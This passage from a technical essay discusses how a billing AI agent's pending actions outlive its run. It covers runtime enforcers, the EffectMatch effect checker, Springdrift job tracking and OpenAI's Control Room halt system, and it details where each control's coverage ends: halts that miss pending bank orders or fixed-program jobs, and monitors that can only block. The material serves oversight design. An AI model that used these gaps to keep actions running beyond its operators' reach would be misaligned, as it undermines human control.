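1. It sends the cancellation to the system that holds the item.
2. It waits for confirmation and checks that the effect didn't happen first.
3. It assigns any obligation that is still open to somebody who can meet it another way.

If the company cancels bank order P-208 and nobody submits a new order in time, the cancellation causes the company to miss Friday's deadline. But the company may pay twice if it submits the new order before the bank confirms the cancellation.

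The webhook is easier to cancel because the company didn't require it. Deleting it doesn't settle disputes that customers have already filed, so some refunds may still be due. The company can also delete the nightly job if it doesn't need the reminders, and it can withdraw the email until the provider starts sending it.

Cancelling can also change the score, as it did when Casheekar and Tangirala cancelled delayed writes. An evaluator who cancels everything to clean up a test environment should therefore record the cancellation instead of counting the unpaid invoice as the agent's failure.

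### Transferring

A new owner needs the order number, the due date, the source of evidence and permission to cancel. The previous owner should stay responsible until the new one accepts, so that the item always has an owner. Naming a role, such as the head of accounts, is safer than naming a person who may leave.

The payment needs an owner because the agent's run is over and somebody has to act if the account is empty on Thursday. The job and the webhook need one too, since customers may complain about reminders or refunds. For the email, it may be enough for somebody to read the mailbox that receives failure notices. The owner can also be a program that queries the bank and alerts a person, but the program can't decide where to find missing money without a rule from the company.

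### Expiring unless somebody renews

In computer science, a lease is a right that ends unless its holder renews it. The company could give the nightly job a lease until 31 January. The scheduler would warn the owner a week earlier, then delete the job on 31 January unless the owner had set a new date.

A lease suits items for which stopping by mistake is safer than continuing by mistake. If the owner overlooks the warning, the reminders stop and some customers pay late, but a forgotten job can't run for years. A lease doesn't suit the payment, because an expired order leaves the supplier unpaid. The email may need an expiry date if its content goes out of date. For example, a message announcing a Tuesday delivery shouldn't arrive on Friday after three days of retries.

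| Item | Wait | Cancel | Transfer | Expire unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment | Yes, with a check on Friday | Only if it is wrong, and then replace it | Yes, to accounts | No |
| (b) Email | Yes, until delivery or a failure notice | Only if it is wrong | Only the failure notices | Only if its content goes out of date |
| (c) Nightly job | Only up to a cut-off | Yes, if nobody needs it | Yes | Yes |
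| (d) Refund webhook | Only up to a cut-off | Yes, but handle existing disputes | Yes | Yes |

### What a monitor that can only block cannot do

People forget to check and renew things, so a company may want a program to settle some items automatically. Research on runtime enforcement covers programs called enforcers, which monitor a system and intervene to keep it within a policy.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, analyse an enforcer whose only power is to terminate the system before an action that would break the policy. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent this way, and ones it can only observe. Clock ticks are only observable, because no program can stop time.

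They compare two policies. One forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The enforcer can guarantee this by blocking logins until enough time has passed. The other requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and the enforcer can't guarantee it:

1. After a request and three clock ticks, the system has not yet broken the policy, so the enforcer must let it continue.
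2. The next event may be a fourth tick, which breaks the policy.
3. The enforcer can't prevent the tick.

The delivery policy has a deadline, so a monitor can detect every violation, but only when it is too late to prevent it. Similarly, an enforcer that can only block actions could stop the billing agent from paying the wrong account, but it couldn't get the supplier paid by Friday.

### Suppressing, causing and observing

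To make a required action happen, an enforcer must be able to start it. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, sort events into three groups, with examples from a system that stores personal data:

- **Suppressable events** are ones the enforcer can prevent, such as the use of a person's data.
- **Causable events** are ones it can order the system to perform, such as deleting the data.
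- **Only-observable events** are ones it can neither prevent nor cause, such as a person's request for deletion.

They write policies in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds variables such as user and data numbers to the time limits of MTL. One policy comes from the European Union's data protection law:

□(∀*c*, *d*, *u*. deletion_request(*c*, *d*, *u*) → ◇[0,30] delete(*c*, *d*, *u*))

If user *u* requests the deletion of data *d* in category *c*, the system must delete the data within 30 days. Suppose a user makes a request on day 10 and the system does nothing:

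| Day | What the system still has to do | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Delete the data within 30 days | None |
| 11 | Delete the data within 29 days | None |
| 39 | Delete the data within 1 day | None |
| 40 | Delete the data now | Orders the deletion |
| 41 | Obey the general rule for future requests | None |

As in progression, the enforcer carries the unfinished requirement forward, but on day 40 it also deletes the data if the system hasn't. It waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with a system that would have deleted the data by itself. The requirement needs a deadline because with a plain "eventually", the enforcer could postpone the deletion forever.

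An earlier enforcer in *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) could cause and suppress actions, but it wasn't proactive. It would do nothing on day 40 unless the system reported an event. *In the Nick of Time* had already proposed acting before a deadline in a simpler policy language. Its method derives the required actions from the policy, so developers don't have to specify remedies by hand.

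Enforcement can also guarantee rules that monitoring can never confirm, such as that no email ever goes to a wrong address. An enforcer that can identify wrong addresses and block every email before it leaves can uphold this rule for as long as it runs.

Hublet and colleagues tested their tool on policies from the data protection law, using a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days. The tool could enforce all the policies in the study in real time. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that keeps a queue of obligations with deadlines. It removes obligations that new events have met and causes an event when a deadline is at risk. It ran up to 30 times as fast as earlier work, and its maximum throughput was 1,000 to 10,000 events per second.

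### Which billing events an enforcer can control

An enforcer's powers depend on its connection to the system, as *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) points out. It also allows an event to be both causable and suppressable. Suppose the company's enforcer has access to its scheduler, refund program and bank interface:

| Event | Can the enforcer prevent it? | Can the enforcer cause it? |
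|---|---|---|
| The company submits a payment order | Yes | Yes |
| The bank executes the order | Only by cancelling the order in time | No |
| The nightly job sends reminders | Yes | Yes |
| A customer files a dispute | No | No |
| The company issues a refund | Yes | Yes |

The rule that every dispute leads to a refund within 24 hours is enforceable because, if the webhook's program crashes, the enforcer can order the refund just before the deadline.

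The rule that the bank executes every scheduled payment within 72 hours is harder to enforce, because the enforcer can't make the bank execute a payment. It could satisfy the rule by preventing the agent from scheduling any payments, but then no supplier would be paid. Researchers exclude such solutions with a second requirement, called transparency, that an enforcer must not change behaviour that already complies with the policy.

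The company can instead enforce a weaker rule:

□(scheduled → ◇[0,72] (executed ∨ alerted))

If the bank hasn't executed the payment by 16:05 on Thursday, the enforcer alerts the accounts department, which then has until the end of Friday to pay another way. This arrangement guarantees only the alert, so the payment may still not be made.

Even for causable actions, the guarantee assumes that commands arrive in time and that the system carries them out. Hublet and colleagues require the interval between clock ticks to be longer than the sum of the system's processing time, the enforcer's computing time and the time taken by two messages between them. Their model also assumes that what the enforcer can do about each event never changes, but the company can no longer stop the bank transfer after Wednesday evening, so a developer has to build that cut-off into the rules.

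### Checking lasting changes before accepting them

Some agent systems check what a call has changed before they allow work that depends on it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares a call's lasting changes with a list that the application approved in advance. The agent can't write that list or report its own results.

In their example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid":

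1. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution, so the agent can't reuse it later.
2. It runs the database command in a transaction that it can still undo.
3. It collects all the resulting changes and finds that an automatic database rule has also created a notification.
4. Since nobody approved the notification, it undoes both changes and stores the rejection. Later programs read this record and don't start work that depends on the payment.

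EffectMatch works fully only if the outside system can hold changes for inspection. With other services, it can control the request and read the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch blocks the next steps but can't undo what has happened.

The researchers ran 12 business tasks three times each and introduced faults such as missing writes and altered values. Plain execution accepted all 117 wrong outcomes, as did a workflow that discarded changes whenever a tool reported an error. EffectMatch accepted none of them and kept all 36 correct runs. In a broader test on 206 tasks, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct runs, while the error-based workflow rejected 21 of them. The approved outcomes in that test came from saved correct runs, but a company would have to specify them itself, which may be the hardest part of using the system.

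In tests with live agents, the agents produced the right result in all 108 runs across six tasks. With EffectMatch, 51 of 54 runs initially saved that result, and the other three saved it when rerun after a correction to the software. In local tests, tasks typically took more than four times as long with the check as without it, but the median increase was only about one millisecond.

EffectMatch can itself leave items open. In 90 test runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the correct business data but before it had recorded the verdict. The dependent work then remained blocked until somebody reconciled the records. Blocking the work avoids acting on an unknown result, but it also delays work that was ready to continue.

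For the billing agent, an exact match at 16:05 on Monday could confirm that the agent created one order with the right amount and date. The match wouldn't show that the bank will execute the order, so any step that needs the money to have moved should wait for Thursday's evidence. EffectMatch treats delayed work as part of the original action only if a developer has registered it and it carries matching identifiers. A later retry or correction counts as a new action and needs new approval, so a clean-up program couldn't cancel the payment under Monday's approval.

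### Agents that keep track of their own jobs

A later run can settle an open item only if information about the item reaches the model. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that adds a summary of pending and overdue jobs to the model's input at the start of every cycle, so the model doesn't have to decide to look for them. A separate scheduler process keeps the job records, so one stuck model call doesn't block other jobs.

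Springdrift checks scheduled work more strictly than a conversation with its operator. It uses only fixed rules to check replies that the operator will read, but it also has a language model evaluate the output of scheduled cycles. Each specialist agent gets 5 to 10 turns by default, and delegation can go only three levels deep.

Limits on scheduled cycles and tokens can also contain the cost of forgotten jobs. The copy of OpenClaw that sent 120,000 tokens every half hour would have exceeded an hourly limit of 100,000 tokens on its first check. But the billing agent's reminder job runs only once a night and could stay below an hourly limit for years, so it still needs an expiry date.

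Brady reports on one deployment with one operator over 23 days, during which the system recovered from 714 model timeouts without manual intervention. That is encouraging for its reliability, but a single case doesn't show how often such an agent would miss or mishandle a scheduled job.

### What a halt order reaches

In an emergency, an operator may want to stop the model at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

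1. A monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
2. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If somebody has stopped the job, the software refuses the request.

The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to update. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests by default. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company has separate procedures for its public services.

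Suppose an operator used a similar system to halt the billing agent at 16:06 on Monday. The agent couldn't produce any output after 16:06:35, so it wouldn't queue the email at 16:07 or create the job and the webhook. But the bank would still have the order from 16:05 and could execute the transfer without the agent. A halt at 16:15 would leave all four items in place.

A halt might stop a scheduled job that calls a model each time it runs, but only if the halt also covers the new session that call starts. If the job runs a fixed program, refusing model output has no effect. The halt also stops the agent that could have cancelled its own items, so somebody else needs the list of order numbers and cancellation functions.

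Isolation reduces this problem at OpenAI. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Without that connection, a model can't leave an order pending at a bank. A billing agent needs access to the bank to do its work, so its operator has to both halt the agent and search for pending items.

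### The costs of keeping items open

A monitor or enforcer has to keep running after the agent stops, and its failure matters most at a deadline. A system that only blocks actions can refuse everything when it fails, as Control Room does, but refusing requests won't make a required payment. The company needs a backup for that, such as a calendar reminder for the accounts department to check the payment on Friday.

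Checking and cancelling also require credentials that stay valid after the run. If each run has its own credential, a company with 200 runs a day and an effect horizon of 11 days has 2,200 active at once. A single shared service needs fewer, but anyone who steals its credential gains access to many more items. The company can limit the damage by separating permissions. A credential that only allows reading the status of P-208 can stay valid for 11 days, while one that allows cancelling the order can expire on Wednesday evening, when it stops being useful.

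Items can also stay open after their owners leave the company. If the employee responsible for the webhook leaves, the webhook may keep issuing refunds while the warnings go to a closed mailbox. A monthly search for items whose owners no longer have active accounts would find it. The company can then let an unclaimed webhook expire, but it should pass an unclaimed payment to a supervisor.

Finally, people may act on a provisional verdict before it changes. Suppose a company compares two agents on Monday, when one passes 90 of 100 runs and the other passes 88, and chooses the first on Tuesday. By Friday, five of that agent's passes and one of the other's have become failures, so the scores are 85 and 87. The company could have waited until Friday or started with a small trial that it could easily stop. If it stores the date and status of each score with every decision based on it, it can at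 least find the decisions it needs to revisit. A training reward is harder to correct, because the developer may have to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and retrain from there.
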